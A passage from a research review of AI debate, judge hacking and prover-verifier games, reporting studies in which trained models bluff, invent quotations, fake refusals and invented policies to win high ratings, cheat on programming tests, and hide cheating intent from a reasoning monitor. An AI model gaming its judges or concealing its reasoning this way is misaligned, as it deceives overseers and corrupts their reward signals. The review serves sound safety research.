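That tactic was length, and Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that accuracy collapsed in early runs without a word limit. They point out that the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the proposer has to prepare for any possible critique. Limits of up to 150 words kept accuracy stable, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. They think debate training probably leads debaters to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

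Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment that another team ran at about the same time. That team trained the open model Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to write harsh critiques with no substance. In a version where the critic spoke last, it learned to approve of the solution at first and denounce it in the final turn.

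Accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because training can still favor correct solutions. The hypothetical judge that the critic has fooled accepts 20 percent of correct solutions and 3 percent of wrong ones, so it is still more than six times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one.

The teams draw different lessons partly because one team's model had less left to learn. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems it was given, and they think this is why the other team weakened it by shortening its reasoning. If most solutions are correct, an honest critic loses most debates, and bluffing may be the easiest way to win more. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, so their critic had more real mistakes to find.

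Kenton and colleagues stress that the judge's verdicts stayed informative after they limited the critic. The other team attributes the empty critiques to a flaw in the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection. It suggests penalizing false objections or having both sides make their final statements at the same time, but does not know whether such changes would produce a robust method or leave developers playing "whack-a-mole" with subtler failures.

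The word limit is a change of this kind. Both teams found that an unrestricted critic learns to bluff, so they disagree mainly about how much a simple rule can fix. The rules in the human debates at OpenAI also stopped one tactic at a time.

Limiting length does not help the judge recognize a good objection. Kenton and colleagues used true answers to train a critic while keeping the proposer fixed. When they rewarded the critic for saying whether a solution was correct, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or because the judge rarely changed its verdict. If the judge does not respond to correct objections, an opponent cannot fully make up for the judge's failure to learn.

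### A weaker judge and the right to reply

If a critic makes up for what the judge cannot do, it should matter more when the judge is weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its explanations to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge even faster than the normal one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy. Letting the proposer reply, which had made no difference with the normal judge, slowed it further and brought accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a critic alone.

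The arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer replied with capital letters and accusations. Still, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics after the reply, perhaps because the proposer had contested the invented claims.

### Whether the critic has to keep learning

Researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, used best-of-N selection as a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A judge scored the combinations, and the researchers calculated what would happen if each side used the best-scoring of N attempts, for different values of N. This let them vary the selection pressure on the proposer and the critic separately, at a cost of about $500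 per question. They used 28 questions from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

On the programming questions, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. But using the most damaging critique instead of a typical one made almost no difference on any of the three tasks. Letting the proposer reply helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with formal proofs.

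These results suggest that a critic does not need to improve, but Kenton and colleagues found in early experiments that a critic not trained alongside the proposer was no better than having no critic. A likely explanation is that picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions optimizes much less against the judge than a full training run does. A fixed critic may be good enough until the proposer learns what the critic overlooks. The Arcadia researchers point out that their method chooses answers separately for each question, so it cannot show how a model learns a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge.

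One of their programming examples also shows how little a judge may check. The task was to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. For three points in a row, starting in the middle, the proposer's formula gave 6. One critique also got 6 and found no error there, and the judge gave the solution a 59 percent chance of being correct. When another critique got 4 and called the formula wrong, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

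The researchers present this as a successful counterexample, but the correct number is 5, because it takes one step to reach an end and then four more on average to reach the other. The formula was wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict, but it did so by accepting a calculation that was also wrong.

### When the judge checks what the critic claims

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when judges make good use of a critic. They did not train any of the models. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges from the same company on programming and logic problems, and compared debate with a format in which the proposer argued for its own answer unopposed. Their score averaged how well the judge identified correct answers and how well it identified wrong ones. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often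 the judge had worked through the problem on its own.

| Debater and judge | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
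| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the three pairings where the judge kept checking the answer, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong ones. In the other two, the judge often summarized the critic's opinion instead of checking the answer. The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Five pairings are too few to determine which of these differences explains why the critic helped in only three. The size of the effect also depends on the instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

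*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later post by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and raises doubts about how independent this checking is. Qwen3.5-35B, a judge that nearly always checked, had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it identified correctly) of 88 percent when the critic was right and 47 percent when the critic was wrong. This is partly because critics make more mistakes on hard questions. But the researchers think that much of the benefit comes from a better-informed critic and that the judge is likely "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion.

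Following the critic was fairly safe in these tests, because the critic could agree with the proposer and got no reward for attacking a correct answer. One reader objected that this makes the setup more like a grader with extra help than a debate. A critic in adversarial training has a strong reason to mislead, and a judge that trusts it would be easy to exploit. This difference may also explain why replies from the debaters added nothing here but helped the weakened judge at DeepMind, where the critic often lied.

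### Judges that reason before they decide

A developer could also try to make a fixed judge harder to fool by letting it reason for longer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests, such as writing tasks, that have no single correct answer. They trained small judges to predict the ratings of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained chat models, with no critic, to get high ratings from the small judges, and used the larger model to rate the chat models' responses.

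The chat models hacked every judge that rated without reasoning first, though larger judges took longer to hack. Ordinary tests of the judges did not predict this. On those tests, the largest judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than a much smaller judge that reasoned.

With judges that reasoned, the larger judge's ratings rose during training too, which seemed to solve the problem. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that one chat model had learned to fool both judges. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused and said that platform policy forbade such writing. It then added a false end-of-answer marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy banning exactly this request. The researchers rewrote the larger judge's instructions several times to warn it about this pattern, but it still gave high ratings.

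The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. GPT-4.1 chose this small model's answers over a baseline model's about 90 percent of the time on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a common benchmark. The small model therefore ranked above Gemini 2.5.

This is a problem for one of DeepMind's plans. For tasks without clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest replacing the truth with the verdicts of a stronger judge that takes no part in training. If one trick fools both judges, the measurements will show steady progress. A critic might have prevented this particular failure, since a judge can easily confirm that the model has refused a harmless request, but Liu and colleagues did not test that.

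### Predicting which weakness a model will find first

Some AI judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:", as correct solutions to mathematics problems. Such a weakness does no harm in training until the model happens to produce the answer and receives a reward. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply how often the model produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it. They call the result the pattern's exposure:

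exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of answers in each training step, p is the share of answers that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of answers with the pattern that it wrongly accepts. Suppose each step has 256 answers. If a pattern appears in 2 percent of them and the judge wrongly accepts 61 percent of those, the model is rewarded for the pattern about 3.1 times per step. If another pattern appears in only 0.5 percent of answers and the judge wrongly accepts 90 percent of those, the model is rewarded for it about 1.2 times. The model should exploit the more common pattern first, although the judge is better at spotting it.

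Such patterns occurred naturally in only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted 14 known patterns in its earlier training data at different rates. They then ran 36 training runs with seven judges, and the model exploited a judge's weakness in 12 of the runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. Testing a judge alone is therefore a poor way to predict which pattern a model will exploit first.

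All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The training algorithm compares each answer with seven others to the same question, and on a hard problem most of those get no reward. A successful trick therefore scores higher than most of the others, and Lyu and colleagues calculate that the resulting update to the model is about 2.6 times as strong as on an easy problem. Developers would use debate mainly for hard questions, where this effect is strongest.

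In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might patch a judge. In two of these, they blocked the pattern the model had exploited before. The model exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later in runs of 300 steps. This resembles a market in which resets are cheap. But the researchers had planted the other patterns themselves, so a model in ordinary training would probably take longer to find one.

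Exposure predicts only which pattern takes over first. Once that pattern fills most of the model's answers, another pattern that the judge accepts even more often can replace it, as long as the model still occasionally produces the second pattern. The study also covers only one small model and can count only patterns that somebody has already described.

None of these runs included a critic. A good critic would lower exposure by making the judge less likely to accept a bad answer, but the critic's own tricks also have an exposure. For example, developers could measure how often a critic invents a quotation and how often the judge believes it. These measurements would help them decide before training whether they need a word limit, a right of reply or a different judge.

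## Retraining the judge between rounds

Lyu and colleagues found that blocking a trick with a rule can push a model towards another one. A developer could instead train the judge on examples of the trick and then let the model try to fool the new judge. The number of steps the model takes to succeed is called the time to exploit. If it grows from round to round, new tricks are becoming harder to find, but if it stays level, the judge has learned little beyond how to recognize old ones.

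The closest equivalent in the market model is the cost of a reset. Faster learning doesn't change that cost, but retraining a judge might raise it. In the worked example with λ = 1, the firm stops resetting if a reset costs 2.5 instead of 1.

Most experiments that retrain a judge don't use debate. One model submits a solution, and a judge, usually called a verifier in this research, assesses it without a critic's help. Any improvement in the verdicts on deceptive solutions therefore comes from the judge's own learning.

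### Why the verifier should commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic game, in which a verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover, a more powerful model, is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the true answer is no, so the two cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no.

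The result depends on who chooses a strategy first. Suppose the true answer is yes half the time and the prover commits first. If its messages reveal nothing, the verifier can only give yes a probability of 50 percent. If its messages differ depending on whether the answer is yes or no, the verifier learns the difference and might give yes a probability of 99 percent when it is correct and 1 percent when it is not. The average is still 50 percent, but the prover's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to yes, which is large when that probability is low. Its average penalty rises from 0.69 to 2.31, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone," after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people cannot tell what is true.

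A verifier that commits first has to choose a rule that works even against the prover's best reply. Anil and colleagues prove that, if a reliable rule exists and the verifier chooses before seeing the question, this order leads to an outcome in which some prover can convince the verifier of every correct yes answer and no prover can convince it of an incorrect one. Such a rule works like expertise in the market model, because changing tactics cannot defeat it.

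Anil and colleagues tested the game on images of 10 by 10 squares that contained a red or blue plus sign. The verifier had to identify the color but could examine only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. High accuracy during training would have proved little, because the verifier might have learned to spot a habit that revealed the prover's deception. They therefore froze the verifier and trained the prover further, or optimized its messages directly. These attacks almost never fooled the verifier, but they always fooled one that had trained with a cooperative prover and had never encountered deception.

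### OpenAI's training rounds

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to language models at OpenAI. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math problems with known answers. Each round had two stages:

1. The researchers trained a verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples came from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.
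2. They trained a prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning. The same model played two roles. In the helpful role, it earned most for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and in the deceptive role for wrong ones.

Both models returned to their starting state before each round, and only the verifier's examples changed. This makes the rounds easy to compare, because every deceptive prover starts with the same abilities. It may also make the verifier look safer than it would be in practice, because a debater in continuous training would keep its skills from earlier rounds and might find the next trick sooner.

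### How long each verifier held out

The deceptive prover needed more steps in later rounds, but this could have been because it shared a model with the helpful prover. To check, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate deceptive provers against the verifiers from five rounds. Two kinds of attack rewarded the prover for wrong solutions that scored well. These attacks counted as successful when 95 percent of the solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. A third kind rewarded only a high score, as in ordinary training against a judge, and counted as successful when fewer than 20 percent of the solutions were correct.

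The table combines these attacks with the results of the main training rounds. Size here means the computation used in a model's initial training.

| Verifier's size compared with the prover | Result of retraining |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Training became unstable and produced weak provers |
| One thousandth | Later verifiers were harder to fool, but two of the three attacks still worked until round 4 |
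| One hundredth | No attack succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
| Equal | Later verifiers were no harder to fool |

When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, one round of retraining stopped all three attacks for as long as Kirchner and colleagues ran them. This is the clearest evidence that what a judge learns can also work against new tricks. The verifier may still have had weaknesses, though. They did not try attacks that use a model's internal workings, and solutions to grade-school problems are short and fairly standard.

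The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for high scores during the rounds. They let it train until fewer than 20 percent of its solutions were correct, then added those solutions to the next verifier's training examples. The prover generally took longer to reach that point in later rounds. However, when the researchers attacked these verifiers using the rules that specifically rewarded wrong solutions, later verifiers were only sometimes harder to fool.

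### Why some verifiers did not improve

The smallest verifiers may have been unable to check the solutions. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A prover trained against a tiny verifier repeatedly wrote that it would define "some useful concepts" and then gave the answer as 385 dollars.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that an equal-sized verifier fails for a different reason, which is that a prover so similar to it can more easily predict its mistakes. They did not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused either failure. If they are right about similarity, retraining the judge could help less than hoped in experiments like Google DeepMind's, where the judge started out about as good at mathematics as the model it judged.

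The rule for rewarding the prover also mattered. Kirchner and colleagues compared a rule that prioritized persuasion with one that prioritized the assigned role. The following example applies both to a deceptive prover that writes four solutions to a problem.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward, persuasion first | Reward, role first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
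| Correct and fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Correct and unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −2 |

When the reward puts the prover's role first, the deceptive prover gets a higher reward for any wrong solution than for any correct one. It therefore learned quickly to give wrong solutions but took longer to make them convincing. Under this rule, the time to exploit fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose again only from round 5.

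A likely reason is that the helpful and deceptive provers wrote in recognizably different styles. A very small model could tell them apart throughout training, so the verifier could score well on its examples by recognizing the style, without checking any mathematics. Recognizing the style stops helping once a deceptive prover changes it. When persuasion came first, the small model could also easily tell the styles apart in early rounds, but by the last round it could do little better than guess.

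### Subtler mistakes and human checkers

The solutions that fooled the verifier changed over the rounds. An early one made three arithmetic errors: 45 + 90 = 110, 3 × 60 = 150 and 150 − 110 = 33. In a later one, two roommates had to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution was orderly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it charged them for four gallons instead of three. When GPT-4 rated the solutions in small portions, the average rating rose over the rounds, but the worst portion of each solution was still rated very low. These mistakes could still be found, unlike the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

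People seemed to catch deceptive solutions less often in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues gave ten paid checkers a minute to judge each solution, and their accuracy on the deceptive ones started fairly high but then fell. The researchers call this pilot study potentially flawed because the checkers saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could explain the fall. But if the checkers were improving with practice, the drop in accuracy understates how misleading the later solutions were.

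The main human study was more careful but covered only honest attempts. Seventy-five people made almost 16,000 judgments, with 45 seconds for each. Nobody told them whether they were right, and each worked for at most four hours, so they had little chance to learn. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately when those came from later rounds, presumably because the later solutions were clearer.

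Retraining therefore protected the verifier better than it protected people. The mistakes that still got past the verifier became harder for people to notice, which is a problem for any plan in which people audit an AI judge.

### Where the correct verdicts come from

Kirchner and colleagues used the true answers both to label the verifier's examples and to calculate the prover's reward. The method depends on labels that debate would usually lack, as does the limit on a learning judge's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues expect it to be less useful where true answers are scarce. They hope that training on problems with known answers will carry over to other subjects, but they tested only one set of math problems.

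More recent work on the game has kept this requirement. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to remove a different drawback, the loss of accuracy that comes from making solutions easy to check. They report that OpenAI's prover solved about 60 percent of its problems, compared with 80 percent for a model trained only to be correct. They instead use one model to solve the problem and another, the translator, to rewrite the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. A deceptive translator receives the correct answer so that it can argue for a wrong one.

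The translated solutions were correct 56.9 percent of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0 percent. A prover trained in the ordinary game was correct 22.3 percent of the time. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution.

The deceptive translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. This agrees with OpenAI's finding, but Kim and Lee reported only two rounds and used small models that were already old. They also did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

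### Setting the pace

Kirchner and colleagues trained the two sides in turn. If both sides train together, someone has to set how fast each learns. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a fixed reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. One model, the Hacker, was trained to get high ratings, and another, the Auditor, was trained to detect undeserved ones from the reward model's internal activity. The Hacker also received a higher reward when the Auditor classified its answers as genuine.

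At first, the Auditor learns at regular intervals. After this warm-up, it learns only while the Hacker is succeeding, meaning the Auditor's average confidence in the Hacker's recent answers is above a set level. Otherwise the researchers freeze the Auditor until the Hacker catches up. If the Auditor got too far ahead, it would reject nearly everything, and the Hacker would get no hint about which attempts came closest. The Auditor would then run out of new tricks to learn from.

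Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) had already used a very similar schedule in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, for a model that plays chords to a live melody. They updated their detector once for every five updates of the music model during the first 200 steps, and afterwards only when the music model was doing well against it. The detector learned to tell generated chords from real ones, so it did not need correct verdicts. Anil and colleagues used the reverse ratio in one test, updating the verifier five times for every prover update. This is closer to what Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend for prover-estimator debate.

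These schedules may not suit debate training. The Hacker exists only to give the Auditor practice, so letting it succeed for a while does no harm. In debate, developers want to use the proposer after training, and every step on which a trick works trains it to be dishonest. This is a reason to let the judge's training get ahead of the proposer's.

### Remembering old tricks

A retrained judge can also forget an early trick if examples of it disappear from its training, and the debaters may then be able to use that trick again. Kirchner and colleagues gave each earlier round the same share of the verifier's examples. Kim and Lee instead doubled the weight with every round. If they had continued for ten rounds, examples from round 1 would have made up about 0.1 percent of the total, compared with 9 percent under equal shares. Beigi and colleagues stored only the old tricks that the Auditor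 still missed and removed each one once the Auditor learned to recognize it.

After training the Auditor, Beigi and colleagues froze it and used it to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while they trained a new model. They compared this with retraining the reward model once on the Hacker's answers. The table shows how often one of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, agreed with a user at the expense of accuracy and how often it cheated on programming tests.

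| Training method | Agreed with the user wrongly | Cheated on programming tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained once | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

A single retraining removed much of the damage, and the Auditor removed more. Beigi and colleagues say this is because the model can eventually get around a one-time fix, while the Auditor checks every answer throughout training. But the Auditor had also stopped learning by this stage, so a model could in principle get around it too. The Auditor's advantage may instead come from its access to the reward model's internal activity. Among answers with similarly high ratings, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average score of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. GPT-4, which could read only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34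 respectively.

Some of what the Auditor learned carried over to other tricks. Beigi and colleagues measured how often it rated a random genuine answer above a random exploit, where guessing would score 50 percent. An Auditor trained on either flattery or excessive length scored 75 to 77 percent on the other. Transfer to or from cheating on programming tests was much weaker, at 55 to 62 percent. The Auditor did better than the credit card customers did when they met a new kind of fee, but its performance still depended on how similar the tricks were.

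The Auditor also needed fewer correct labels than OpenAI's verifiers. Its genuine examples were answers that people preferred and that passed a check of actual task performance. For examples of exploits, Beigi and colleagues looked for answers that were rated higher than the preferred ones for reasons that did not match the usual difference between good and bad answers. Using measured performance to identify the exploits instead worked about as well.

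### When both sides share a blind spot

Without an outside check, two models that train together can settle on the same mistake. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes this as a serious risk of updating the evaluator alongside the model it evaluates. The survey cites URPO, a method in which one model produced both the answers and the verdicts. The model's own verdicts were often not enough to make it a reliable judge, and it still needed data on human preferences.

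The time to exploit cannot reveal a shared blind spot by itself. It measures how long a prover takes to get wrong solutions accepted, so measuring it requires knowing which solutions are wrong. If the only labels came from the judge, a successful trick would count as a correct answer, and the measured time could keep rising even as the prover succeeded.

The model can also learn to evade a better evaluator. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning was good at detecting cheating on programming tasks. Once the monitor's verdict affected the reward, the model continued to cheat but learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues also report Wolf and colleagues' finding that repeatedly refreshing a reward model helps only under certain methods of updating it and reusing earlier data.

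They recommend either continued human feedback or an explicit contest in which the evaluator has to learn from the other model's attacks. A contest supplies difficult examples, but the evaluator still needs an independent way to tell which ones it has judged wrongly.

### How trained judges handle newer models

A judge can fall behind even if nobody is trying to fool it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from four older models, which solved 17 to 26 percent of a set of difficult math problems. They tested these judges on answers from five mostly newer models, which solved 42 to 50 percent. In each test, the judge saw a correct and a wrong answer by the same model and had to choose the correct one. The table shows the range of results across three base models and three training methods.

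| Comparison | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Judges trained on older answers: newer answers instead of older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Newer answers: judges trained on newer answers instead of older ones | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Older answers: judges trained on newer answers instead of older ones | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| New questions instead of questions from training | −10.2 to +0.6 |

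Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop, because eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers did better on those than on older ones. Retraining always helped, and the retrained judges lost little of their ability to assess older answers. A developer may not have to train a new judge from scratch. When Singh and colleagues continued training three older judges on newer answers, one matched a judge trained only on those answers, and the others came within 0.7 and 3.3 points.

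The drop on new questions is more worrying for debate, where the judge would have to rule on questions outside its training. Part of the drop probably occurred because the judges had memorized answers to the old questions. The new questions came from the same sets as the old ones, and moving from school mathematics to, say, assessing a research plan would be a much larger change.

Singh and colleagues used true answers to create every pair, and none of the models was trained to fool the judges. Their results therefore show how judges perform as AI models improve in ordinary ways. A judge could go out of date much faster if models were deliberately trained to exploit its weaknesses.

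### Debates with a trained judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained GPT-4 Turbo as a judge on human verdicts from earlier debates and single-adviser sessions about short stories, including those that Michael and colleagues had collected. This made the judge more accurate and less inclined to agree with whoever was arguing. A judge can be trained this way without the true answers, though it may copy people's mistakes.

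They then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates before this judge, without updating the judge on the new debates. The debater's estimated win rate against an average version of itself rose from 31 to 67 percent, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. When the researchers trained a single adviser to persuade the same judge, accuracy showed no clear trend.

The judge had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the arguments. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as much text from the story, while trained advisers quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' methods did not depend on one judge's peculiarities, since the debaters that did best with the trained judge also did best with GPT-4o, which had no such training (a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for advisers).

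This was a fairly easy test for the judge, which was a more capable model than the debaters and only lacked access to the story. The debaters' replies to each other seemed to matter little, since single-turn debates were just as accurate. The judge benefited mainly from seeing evidence for both answers.

Researchers at Anthropic had tried something similar a year earlier, as Radhakrishnan describes in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. According to slides from *Alignment Workshop 2023*, they trained a judge based on Claude 2 and then optimized debaters against it. Judge accuracy rose from 73 to 78 percent, and the debaters gained 100 Elo points, enough to beat their earlier versions about 64 percent of the time. However, Arnesen and colleagues say this work did not show a significant increase in accuracy. The figures also don't show how much of the gain in accuracy came from better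 judging and how much from better arguments.

Researchers usually treat the judge in debate training as fixed, according to *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*. Combining debate with OpenAI's rounds would be straightforward on math problems. Developers could add each round's debates to the judge's training examples, label them with the true answers and count the steps until a dishonest debater starts winning again. Running the same rounds without a critic would show how much the critic adds to what the judge learns. Hiding the true answers to half the problems from the judge would show whether it also improves on unlabeled questions.
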